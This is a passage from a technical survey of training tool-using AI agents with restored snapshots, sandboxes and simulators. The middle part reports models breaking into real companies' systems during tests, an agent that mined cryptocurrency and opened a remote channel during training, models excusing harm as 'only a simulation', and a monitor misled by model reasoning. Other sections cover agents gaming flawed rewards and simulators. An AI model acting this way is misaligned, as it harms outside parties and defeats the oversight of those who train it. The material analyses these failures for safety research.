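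*BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) applies live forking to GRPO training on desktop tasks. The system also stores each tool call's result and the state it produced. When a new run begins with exactly the same calls, it reuses the stored state instead of executing them again. The system also predicts slow calls and runs them in a fork while the model is still writing, then discards the fork if the prediction was wrong. Together, these measures cut one pass through the training tasks from 20.8 to 17.0 minutes, and average reward stayed the same.

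Reusing stored results can distort credit, though. Suppose a test passes half the time by chance, and the stored result is a pass. Every run that takes the same path then receives that pass, so eight such runs provide one observation of the test instead of eight. Huang and colleagues note that sharing random outcomes can alter the training updates.

### Training on branches with BPO and Shepherd

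BPO runs the agent through a task once and picks the turns at which the model was least certain how its next action would begin. It then restores the environment to each of those turns, samples several alternative actions, and compares the final rewards of actions sampled at the same turn.

BPO's analysis shows exactly how much noise the shared beginning removes. With K runs in each comparison,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{separate}})-\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_{\text{branch}})=\frac{K}{K-1}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_t)\big)$$

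The right-hand side measures how much the runs already differ in expected final reward when they reach turn t. Suppose half of the billing agent's runs reach turn 30 in the right account, with a value of 0.82, and half in the wrong one, with a value of 0.30. The variance of the final reward is 0.246, of which 0.068 comes from the difference between the accounts. Comparing branches from the same snapshot at turn 30 therefore removes about 27% of the variance. If every run had the same value at turn 30, branching there would remove none.

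With a 7-billion-parameter model, BPO solved 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of software faults, compared with 24.0% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BPO scored 67.8%, while training without branches on about the same number of runs scored 62.4%. Branching at random turns scored 64.5%, so choosing uncertain turns accounted for more than half of BPO's gain over training without branches. Each SWE-bench snapshot took 1.9 seconds, compared with 182 seconds for an average run, and branching added about 4% to the time per run.

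*Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records every model action, tool call and environment change in a Git-like history. The system returns to a past state five times faster than Docker's standard way of saving a container. A second agent reads the history and chooses where to fork. Forking this way doubled the improvement from GRPO on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. *SPROUT*, which presents a competing method, objects that Shepherd saves only the agent's workspace and relies on a stronger outside model to choose the forks. If it does rely on a stronger model, some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge of where the run went wrong.

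### SPROUT

SPROUT targets software tasks on which a single attempt can take hours. Under GRPO, a task contributes nothing to training if every attempt fails, because each reward then equals the group average. SPROUT returns to intermediate points of those failed attempts and tries to turn some of them into successes.

Each attempt runs in its own microVM. After every turn, the system saves the changes to the whole disk together with the matching conversation. It doesn't save memory, so it bans background processes and requires every command to finish before the turn ends. Everything the agent carries into the next turn is therefore on disk, and restoring means starting a new machine from the saved disk. The ban makes it practical to take a snapshot after every turn, but it rules out tasks in which the agent must start a server in one turn and query it in the next.

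SPROUT uses more than the reward to choose where to branch. When an attempt fails, the verifier (the program that checks the solution) also reports details such as which tests failed. The model being trained reads this report under separate instructions, selects a turn to return to and writes a replacement for the next turn. An earlier design added a hint to the conversation, but the agent tended to quote it, including the names of hidden tests. The replacement turn therefore has to read like the agent's own work, and during training a judge rejects any replacement that mentions hidden tests or other branches.

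A training group has eight attempts: two independent runs from the start and three branches from each. The next step depends on the two full runs.

If at least one run succeeds, the model picks one return point in each run, and the branches continue from there without a replacement turn. GRPO assigns each attempt credit relative to all eight attempts, including the division by the standard deviation. For the branches, training uses only the turns after the fork.

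If both fail, the branches start with the guided replacement turns. A successful branch receives a credit of 1 and a failed branch 0, while the two full runs keep the usual group-relative credit. If three of the six branches succeed, each full run gets −0.77. The model is also trained on the turns that the first successful branch from each run inherited. Those turns receive +1 from the branch and −0.77 from the failed run. If the attempts are about equally long, these credits nearly cancel, and training mainly discourages the abandoned turns and encourages the repair.

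SPROUT's credit is less precise than its snapshots would allow, because its group average mixes attempts from different states, whereas BPO compares branches from the same state. Suppose one of two full runs succeeds (reward 1) and its three branches resume from a state with a value of 0.82. The other run fails (reward 0), and its three branches resume from a state with a value of 0.30. The expected group average is then 0.545. Before division by the standard deviation, a branch from the worse state receives a credit of −0.245 on average, even if the agent acts as it normally would there.

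*SPROUT* reports results for Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, trained on 2,115 software tasks and tested on three benchmarks:

| | Untrained | GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard (51 tasks) | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |
| Time per training step | n/a | 3.77 h | 2.28 h |

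SPROUT beat GRPO on all three benchmarks and took 39.5% less time per step, since its branches don't repeat the work before the fork. But GRPO made the model worse on two of them, so on those two the gap between the methods is larger than SPROUT's gain over the untrained model. On DeepSWE, SPROUT scored 3.5 points higher than the untrained model, or about four tasks.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from restoring states. In a separate test of search without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 85.8% of DeepSWE tasks with the full method, 49.6% without the replacement turn, and 53.1% when the reviewing model saw only pass or fail instead of the verifier's details. A single attempt solved 42.5% on average, and four fresh attempts solved 68.1% but used far more tokens than a single attempt. Going back therefore helped little in this test without advice about what to change. The training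 experiment has no comparable breakdown, and GRPO had access only to the reward. The gains are unlikely to be as large on tasks that return only a 0 or a 1.

### Where restoring ends

A restored environment can look right and still differ from the original. In *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026) train agents that operate phone and desktop interfaces. They save checkpoints along a stronger model's successful runs so that the weaker model they are training can practise late steps it would rarely reach by itself. Restoring a checkpoint with CRIU takes about 3 seconds, while replaying ten steps takes 11 to 16. They check that the restored software responds and produces a screenshot, and in further tests they compare what the agent sees and the task's score before and after the restore. They acknowledge that these checks can reveal failures but don't prove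 that the two states are equal, or that they will develop in the same way when delayed events or outside services are involved.

An undetected difference does the least harm when it affects all branches alike, because much of it cancels in the comparison. BPO counts the original run as one of the branches, but that run, unlike the others, never went through a restore. If restoring broke something, the original action would look better than it is. Restoring the state for the original action as well would remove this bias.

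Open connections are a common source of differences. Huang and colleagues' BunshinRL restores connections between programs inside the workspace, such as a browser and a local web server, but closes those to the outside. A remote server keeps only one record of each connection, so if two branches continued on the same one, their messages could mix or an operation could run twice. Chai and colleagues likewise close existing network connections on restore and let each branch open new ones.

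Clocks outside the snapshot keep running. If the billing agent's login expires after fifteen minutes, a branch that starts twenty minutes after the snapshot may be logged out, even though every file has been restored. Restoring the snapshot also doesn't undo what other people have done. A colleague who saw the first branch's entry in a shared system may already have called the customer.

The remedy for remote services depends on the request. Dong and colleagues repeat requests that are harmless to repeat, such as downloading a package. A write to a remote database needs the service's cooperation, such as a transaction it can cancel. The danger grows when branches run in parallel, because each branch may send messages or submit forms, and an ordinary desktop can't distinguish a trial action from a final one, as Huang and colleagues warn in *TClone*.

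The refund example shows how this affects credit. Suppose again that half of the complaining customers are owed a refund, the agent decides correctly 90% of the time after seeing the invoice, and the bank pays every request. The trainer lets the agent refund a customer at once, restores the company's servers and then has the agent ask for the invoice. The local ledger again shows no refund, but the customer has the money. If the customer was owed a refund, a correct decision pays it a second time. If the customer was not owed one, the first payment was a mistake, and the second branch does not reverse it. The branch in which the agent asks therefore ends with the correct payment only when the customer was owed a refund and the agent wrongly refuses it, which happens in 5% of cases.

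| Order of the two branches | Correct after asking | Correct after refunding at once | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate worlds | 90% | 50% | +0.40 |
| Refund first, then ask | 5% | 50% | −0.45 |
| Ask first, then refund | 90% | 5% | +0.85 |

Depending only on the order, asking looks either harmful or more than twice as useful as it is. Choosing the order at random doesn't solve the problem, because the average gap is then +0.20, half the true value, however many customers the trainer includes. These figures assume that the reward reflects the money actually paid. If the reward were based only on the restored ledger and customers behaved as before, the gap would still be +0.40, but half of the customers would have received two refunds.

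## Side effects that leave the sandbox

In the example above, customers received two refunds because the agent's requests reached the bank. A trainer who can't restore the bank's earlier state can instead block the requests with a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions away from real systems. The agent may change anything inside the sandbox, but its calls to outside systems have to pass through a boundary that the trainer controls.

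*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by a team at Alibaba on training an agent called ROME, describes a small program that sits between the agent and the network and applies separate rules to each sandbox's outgoing traffic. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which covers the platform DeepSeek uses to train and test its models, describes access controls meant to stop agents from disrupting their environments.

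### Four ways to handle an outgoing call

When the billing agent asks the bank to pay, the program at the edge of the sandbox can block the call and return an error, or send it to a stub, which returns an invented reply such as "payment accepted". It can also replay the real bank's reply to a similar past call, or let the call through.

The choice changes the credit. Suppose again that half of the complaining customers are due a refund, and that the agent decides correctly 90% of the time after seeing the invoice. Its mistakes are split evenly between wrongful payments and wrongful refusals.

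| Treatment of the payment call | What the scorer checks | Credit for asking | Credit for refunding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block it | Money the customer received | 0 | 0 |
| Return a stubbed or recorded confirmation | Whether the agent refused a customer who was due a refund | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| Use a stub that keeps a ledger | Ledger against the amount due | +0.08 | −0.32 |
| Let it through | Money the customer received | +0.08 | −0.32 |

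If the edge of the sandbox blocks every payment, a case ends correctly only when the customer was due nothing. That happens half the time whatever the agent does, so neither action earns any credit.

The second row is worse because its credit has the wrong sign. The scorer counts every confirmed payment as a success, so hasty refunds always succeed, while asking for the invoice succeeds in 95% of cases. Training on this credit makes the agent more likely to issue hasty refunds.

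A stub that records each payment fixes this without moving any money, as long as the scorer compares the record with what the customer was due. The Alibaba team built similar simulated shops and billing systems. Each keeps its own state, and a check compares the final state with what the task required.

A recorded reply is more realistic than an invented one, but it reflects only the conditions under which it was recorded. If the agent refunds the same customer twice, it gets the same recorded confirmation both times, even though a real bank might have rejected the second payment. There is also no recording for a call that nobody has made before.

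Letting the call through assigns credit correctly if each run deals with a different customer. But every hasty refund then pays out real money, half the time to a customer who was owed nothing.

Even a good ledger misses costs that arise later or elsewhere, such as the staff time needed to recover a wrongful payment. Let C be the cost that the scorer never sees, and let A be the advantage with that cost included. The sandbox then measures, on average,

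$$\hat A(s,a)=A(s,a)+\mathbb{E}[C\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[C\mid s]$$

If an action causes more unseen harm than average, its estimated advantage is too high. Suppose each hasty refund later causes harm equal to 0.2 of a success and asking causes none. The true advantages are then −0.48 for refunding and +0.12 for asking, but the sandbox estimates are still −0.32 and +0.08. Extra runs reduce the noise in these estimates but don't correct the error.

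### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but not which systems were in scope. A configuration error had left the internet open, so calls that the sandbox was supposed to block went through.

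Anthropic's first report, in July 2026, described three incidents identified among 141,006 runs and named Irregular as the outside company whose test environment was involved. Anthropic later identified a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

| Model | What happened | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The most serious case; the model disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real |
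| Internal research model | Lost its target, took neighbouring machines for part of the exercise and broke into an outside system; stopped on recognizing a real company | Some concern about real effects, but biased reading of the evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took a real company with a nearly identical name for its target; downloaded user data and deleted an account | Recognized that the company was real but didn't check whether it had permission |
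| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, couldn't abort because of a fault in the test software, then entered an outside system | Less serious, partly because the model tried to give up eight times |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now considers the behaviour misaligned because of biased reasoning and recklessness, though it found no attempts at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task. It also believes that properly isolating the tests would have prevented the incidents.

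Meta disclosed a similar case in August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness in another company's systems. The coverage doesn't say what the model had been told, but Irregular called it exactly the same problem as in Anthropic's tests. Meta attributed the breach to an inadvertent error and promised a full review. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) distinguishes these configuration errors from a case at OpenAI, where an agent gained internet access on its own through a previously unknown flaw.

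Google's case also involved Irregular. Its Gemini model had to retrieve information from a fictional company's software, but the company shared its name with a real one and the test unintentionally allowed internet access. In May 2026, Gemini entered the protected systems of three real companies. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the model had mistaken them for authorized targets and stopped once it determined they were real. Google reported no damage and did not consider the behaviour misaligned. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) cites a person familiar with the tests who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, which may have contributed to the incident.

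Gemini stopped, which counts in its favour because Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real. But one stop is weak evidence that Gemini would stop reliably. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Blocking all internet access from the sandbox would have prevented these breaches but made the tests less realistic. Irregular argues, in a statement reported in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, that tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 live internet access. The model took a series of unauthorized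 actions in that test too.

### ROME and the unplanned mining

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google happened in tests, but ROME's happened during reinforcement learning. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the team's training servers. Some of it probed internal networks, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected misconfigured network controls or an outside intruder. They then matched the firewall's timestamps to the training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

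The agent had also opened a remote-access channel to an outside address and used the team's graphics processors for cryptocurrency mining. The task prompts hadn't asked for any of this, and the tasks didn't require it. *Let It Flow* calls these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, and doesn't trace them to a particular faulty setting. It describes current models as markedly underdeveloped in safety and controllability.

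The matching timestamps tie the traffic to the agent, but they don't show that rewards made the traffic more common. Credit assignment is one way that could happen. If a run completes its task and also mines cryptocurrency, a score based only on the task gives the whole run positive credit, including the mining. The mining's effects appear on the computing bill and in the firewall's log, but the score doesn't include either.

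### Discounting signs that a system is real

If the trainer undoes all the harm an agent does in training, the agent might learn to treat consequences as unreal. The best evidence that a model can act this way comes from the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the results as real, but during the run the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of actions.

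Part of that gap comes from the method, because the copies had to answer the question and the original run did not. In 27% of actions, the original run's reasoning didn't address the question. But in another 72% it described the results as part of the simulation, so the gap remains large even after excluding the 27%.

Anthropic then edited the evidence at chosen points in the run and continued from there in separate branches. It couldn't restore the real internet, so another Claude model made up the tools' replies in longer continuations. This puts the results in Zhang's model-relative grade. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, Anthropic gave it stronger evidence that the target was a real system. This raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about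 45%.

Changing what the model said about the world barely changed what it did, which counts somewhat against the idea that a false belief caused the harm. Only an unmistakable statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the original plan in every replay, and even then the model looked for a simulated place to publish instead in 22% of replays. The model's talk of a simulation may have been partly an excuse for continuing. Anthropic's readings of the model's internal activity weakly support this, though Anthropic considers them inconclusive.

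The internal research model was more responsive. It backed off in every replay when Anthropic inserted into its reasoning a statement that the situation was real, and in none when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

In the other two incidents, the models were mistaken about permission. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said that its target was a real company in 89% of answers, but it also said that it had permission in 75%. Adding proof that the company was real made almost no difference, while an explicit note from the operator forbidding access stopped it completely. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated either, but it mistook the outside machines for part of the exercise. Training that taught these two models that consequences are real would not have corrected their mistake about permission.

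Newer models still show some of the pattern. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had said the situation was fake in some way. That was true this time, so the test can't measure how often these models would harm a system they believed was real.

That limitation affects safety tests generally, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, recommended deeper investigation of test awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

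### Whether training caused it

The first argument against training is that the agent may learn to assume its environment is simulated. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models may lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Anthropic also found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying that the environment was simulated. In one episode, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card on the grounds that it was in "a sandbox anyway". These episodes came mostly from computer-use tasks, some of which had faults that made the intended solution unavailable.

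But if rewards had taught Mythos 5 this excuse, it should have become more common during training. In the computer-use tasks that Anthropic checked, it fell from 0.65% of episodes early in training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in training, 0.21%, yet took severely harmful actions far less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise. Anthropic found no single root cause.

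A falling rate doesn't rule out training as the cause, however, because the model could have learned a general lesson from many harmless simulations without often stating it. The agent may learn that harm carries no penalty, or only that it carries no penalty in a sandbox. The second lesson is safe only if the agent can reliably tell whether it is in a sandbox, and the Mythos 5 run shows how badly that can fail.

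A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, score lasting harm in only one of them, and then give both mixed evidence about whether a system was real. In its closest experiment, Anthropic started from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training and added a wider range of tasks that teach appropriate boundaries. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The final Mythos 5 scored 4.1. This is good evidence that the choice of training tasks can reduce the problem, but it doesn't show what caused the problem.

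Anthropic also deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged cheating for reward. That version carried out a simulated attack on an outside company in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested did. Faulty rewards can therefore teach a model to cross boundaries, but this result doesn't establish whether undoing the harm afterward has a similar effect.

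### Scoring harm before undoing it

The main reply to this worry is that a trainer can undo harm and still penalize the agent for it. Before restoring the sandbox, the scorer can read the ledger, find the wrongful refund and subtract its cost from the reward. If the scorer also deducts 0.2 for the later costs of each hasty refund, the credit in the earlier example correctly becomes −0.48. The agent receives this penalty even if it has guessed that the bank is a stub.

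To create a boundary task, Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible with a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic had a few early versions of these tasks when it trained Mythos 5, but left them out of the released model's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy. Employees also found the version trained without them much more usable, though its rewards differed in another way too. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake and doubts that the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

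The reply works only for harm that the scorer detects. Someone writing a coding task for ROME would not have thought to deduct points for mining cryptocurrency. A trainer can catch more harm by also scoring what crosses the sandbox's edge, for example by penalizing any outgoing call that the task doesn't need. But the trainer still needs a basis for setting the size of each penalty, and can't learn from a stub how much a wrongful payment harms a real customer.

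A scorer that reads the agent's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it classed the activity as permitted based on the model's talk of a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. When given just the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing.

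## Hand-built simulators and simulated users

A trainer can replace not just the bank but a whole environment, such as an online shop with its payment system and customers, with a hand-written program called a simulator. The simulator's entire state is on the trainer's machines. The trainer can therefore restart it or branch from any point without moving real money, but credit computed from those runs is only as accurate as the simulator.

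### Copied websites and mock services

Real websites are hard to train on even when the agent does no harm. *Weblica* (2026) reports that timeouts and bot detection made earlier training on live sites unstable. Several groups therefore build copies of websites. *WebHarbor* (2026) gives a coding agent written instructions for copying a site. The agent explores the original in a real browser, captures its pages, searches, logins and forms, and then builds a working copy with user accounts and a starting database. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process and produces 244 copies with 12,984 tasks.

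The trainer restarts such a copy by replacing its database. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a training recipe for computer-use agents, does this before every run, using a read-only snapshot of the starting data. Branching in the middle of a run requires a full snapshot.

A mock service works the same way without the web pages. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a system that generates business databases with matching tools and has produced over 20,000 tasks. Each database rejects changes that break the business rules. Each task has a starting database and a target database, so the trainer can score individual steps as well as the final result. If an action breaks a rule or moves the database further from the target, the trainer subtracts a penalty from that turn's GRPO credit.

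However, this step score can't fall below its starting level, so if the agent's first change to the database is a wrongful refund that breaks no coded rule, only the final check catches it.

### A τ-bench task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark of customer-service tasks. Its retail part has 500 customers, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which change the database. A policy document sets the rules, and a language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent can't see.

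In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent should look up the prices, tell her the two amounts (54.04 and 41.64) and return the bottle. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent's messages contain both figures. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

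Although the shop's rules don't let the agent undo the return, the trainer can copy the database just before the return and try the exchange in another branch.

| Part of the task | How it works | After a restore |
|---|---|---|
| Database and tools | Python functions read and change the stored data | The same call gives the same result |
| Rules | A fixed document | Identical |
| Customer | A language model reads its instruction and the conversation, then samples a reply | Same instruction and conversation, but a newly sampled reply |
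| Final check | A program compares the database and messages with the answer | The same ending gets the same reward |

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes simulators in which code carries out each change from those in which a language model generates it. τ-bench combines the two, and only the language models add randomness, though they add a lot. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its estimated chance of solving a task in all of eight attempts was only about 25%. The database and instructions were identical each time, so all of the variation came from the sampled messages. A trainer therefore still needs many branches, even though it can restore the database perfectly.

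A later version, τ²-bench, has a telecom domain in which the customer can also call tools, as *MUA-RL* (2025) describes. A snapshot of this domain has to include whatever the customer's tools can change.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward of 1 doesn't guarantee good service. The agent may return an item without the customer's confirmation, which breaks the rules but leaves the database in the correct state. Skipping the confirmation therefore doesn't lower the agent's reward. If asking for confirmation sometimes derails the conversation, training will discourage the agent from asking.

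### How small errors add up

Suppose the simulator has a transition error of at most e per step. This means that for any state and action, the real and simulated probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most e. Now imagine running the same agent in both worlds side by side, with the random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step, the two runs stay identical with probability at least 1 − e, so they are still identical after T steps with probability at least (1 − e)^T. Identical runs get the same reward. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, runs that have separated can differ by at most 1. With V̂ for the value in the simulator,

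$$|\hat V - V|\;\le\;1-(1-e)^T\;\le\;Te$$

An error of 1% per step over 50 steps gives Te = 0.5, which is more than the 0.40 gap between asking for the invoice and refunding at once. The exact expression in the middle is 0.395, just under the gap. But the gap is the difference between two values that can err in opposite directions, so the estimate of it can be off by up to 0.79.

A simple fault can reach the limit for a single value. Suppose a real service drops one call in a hundred, any dropped call ruins the task, and the simulator never drops a call. An agent that always succeeds at 50-call tasks in the simulator will succeed only 60.5% of the time with the real service.

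Most simulators do better than this worst case, because many errors don't affect the result and others affect all actions alike. If a fault halves the success rate of both billing actions, the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.20, but asking is still better. The sign of the credit changes only when the fault favours the worse action enough to outweigh the real gap.

### A fault that reverses the credit

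Suppose that in 45% of cases a colleague has already refunded the charge, so a hasty refund pays the customer twice. The mock ledger has only a yes-or-no field for whether a charge was refunded, so a second refund leaves the field at "yes" and the simulator counts the case as correct. Hasty refunds then succeed 95% of the time in the simulator, compared with 50% in reality.

| | Real world | Simulator |
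|---|---|---|
| Success after asking | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Success after refunding at once | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Value of the opening state | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Advantage of asking | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Advantage of refunding at once | −0.32 | +0.04 |

Training on the simulated credit makes the agent refund more often. If it learned to always refund, its success rate in the simulator would rise from 91% to 95%, but its real success rate would fall from 82% to 50%.

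An average accuracy score could easily miss this fault. An error of 0.45 at one step of a 50-step run averages out to 0.9% per step, so the simulator would look more than 99% accurate.

Copies of websites are prone to this kind of fault. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) used a coding agent to rebuild real sites from screenshots, test the copies in a browser and repair them. The paper says that a copy is "not perfectly identical" to the original. A screenshot of a refund page doesn't show what the payment system does when two people refund the same charge.

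### Comparisons with real people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people across 165 retail and airline tasks. They also had 31 language models play the customer, and used GPT-5.2 as the agent in every conversation. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier than people did, but four models trained to imitate people made them harder, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

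The simulated customers were too cooperative. Short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote, and simulated customers tended to give all their details at the start. This could distort credit in the refund example. If the simulated customer attaches the invoice to the first message, asking for it gains nothing and will get too little credit.

The final check's results also differed from the participants' judgments. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that received a 1. Some of these differences may not be errors in the check, because a customer can't see the database and may believe a false confirmation. But if the reward is wrong, even a perfectly realistic simulated customer won't correct the credit based on it. The participants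 were paid to play a role, so the comparison doesn't show how customers behave when their own money is at stake.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) includes a second comparison, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used GPT-4o as the agent and 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. The simulated average was therefore 50%, fairly close to the 45.2% success rate with American participants. But the simulated rates were too low for some tasks and too high for others. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on tasks where every simulated conversation had failed and 39.0% on tasks with 60% simulated success.

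Part of the difference on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them, because an agent can fail a task five times in a row by bad luck. Any remaining difference matters for training, because an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every simulated run fails, even if some of its actions would work with people.

The gap between simulated and human success rates also varied by dialect. Averaged across difficulty levels, it was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Credit assigned using such a simulator would be less reliable for the second group.

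The evidence on websites is less direct. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,856 runs from their copied sites, and its success rate rose by 9.9 percentage points on the REAL benchmark and by 13.3 on WebArena-Verified. Both benchmarks also consist of copied sites, so these results show that skills transfer from one set of copies to another. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks on a copied site and on the original.

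### Agents that exploit the simulator

A simulator can become less accurate during training even if nobody changes it. Training favours actions with high simulated values, and some of those values are high only because the simulator is wrong. The agent then spends more time in situations the simulator models badly.

*LOGIGEN* reports a controlled comparison of two versions of a 32-billion-parameter agent. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer during training, at a temperature of 0.1 for one version and 1.0 for the other. A lower temperature makes a model's word choices less random, so the first customer was much more predictable. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's retail score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed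 high throughout, so the agent hadn't simply become worse at the task. The agent trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other.

*LOGIGEN* attributes this to the agent learning phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from its training partner. The scores fit this explanation but don't identify the phrasings. Simulated users also often agree with the agent's mistakes, according to *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026). If the reward depends on the approval of a simulated billing customer who accepts any refund as correct, the agent has no reason to check the invoice.

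Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether the choice of simulator affects how well the trained model serves people. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same judges and algorithm, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a person, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in real chats. Then 283 participants worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

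The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, which is no better than chance. The one trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1%. Yet the first assistant's average score from the judges had risen from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it worked with the role-playing user. This is the strongest evidence here that gains in a simulator can fail to carry over to people, although the tasks involved no tools or irreversible actions.

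Further tests compared an assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to one trained with a role-playing user. As conversations got longer, the gap between them widened in tests with the fine-tuned user but stayed roughly flat in tests with the role-playing user. The error bound would suggest this, since each extra turn gives an unfamiliar user another chance to take the conversation somewhere the assistant never encountered in training.

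### Varying the simulator

One remedy is to train on many versions of the simulator, so that the agent can't rely on the faults of any one of them. The simplest way is to raise the sampling temperature of the model that plays the customer. *LOGIGEN* also suggests using several different models as customers and having them interrupt or make mistakes. For websites, *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of each copied site, imitating how real pages change over the years.

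Variation helps only with the features the designer thinks to vary. If the ledger never recorded a double payment, hasty refunds would succeed 95% of the time no matter which of a hundred personalities the trainer gave the billing customers.

Suppose the trainer does know that double payments happen but not how common they are, and varies their share evenly between 0% and 45%. Hasty refunds then succeed 72.5% of the time on average, and their advantage is −0.14. The sign is now correct, but the credit is less than half as large as the true value of −0.32.

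### Fitting the simulator to records

The trainer can also fit the simulator to records of real behaviour, which is more dependable than prompting alone. When Zhou and colleagues told a model to imitate the human habits they had observed, some features became more realistic, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29 on 50 tasks. This error is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Suh and colleagues trained a better assistant by giving the role-playing user personalities, but fine-tuning that user on real chats helped more. Using a larger model improved results only for the fine-tuned user.

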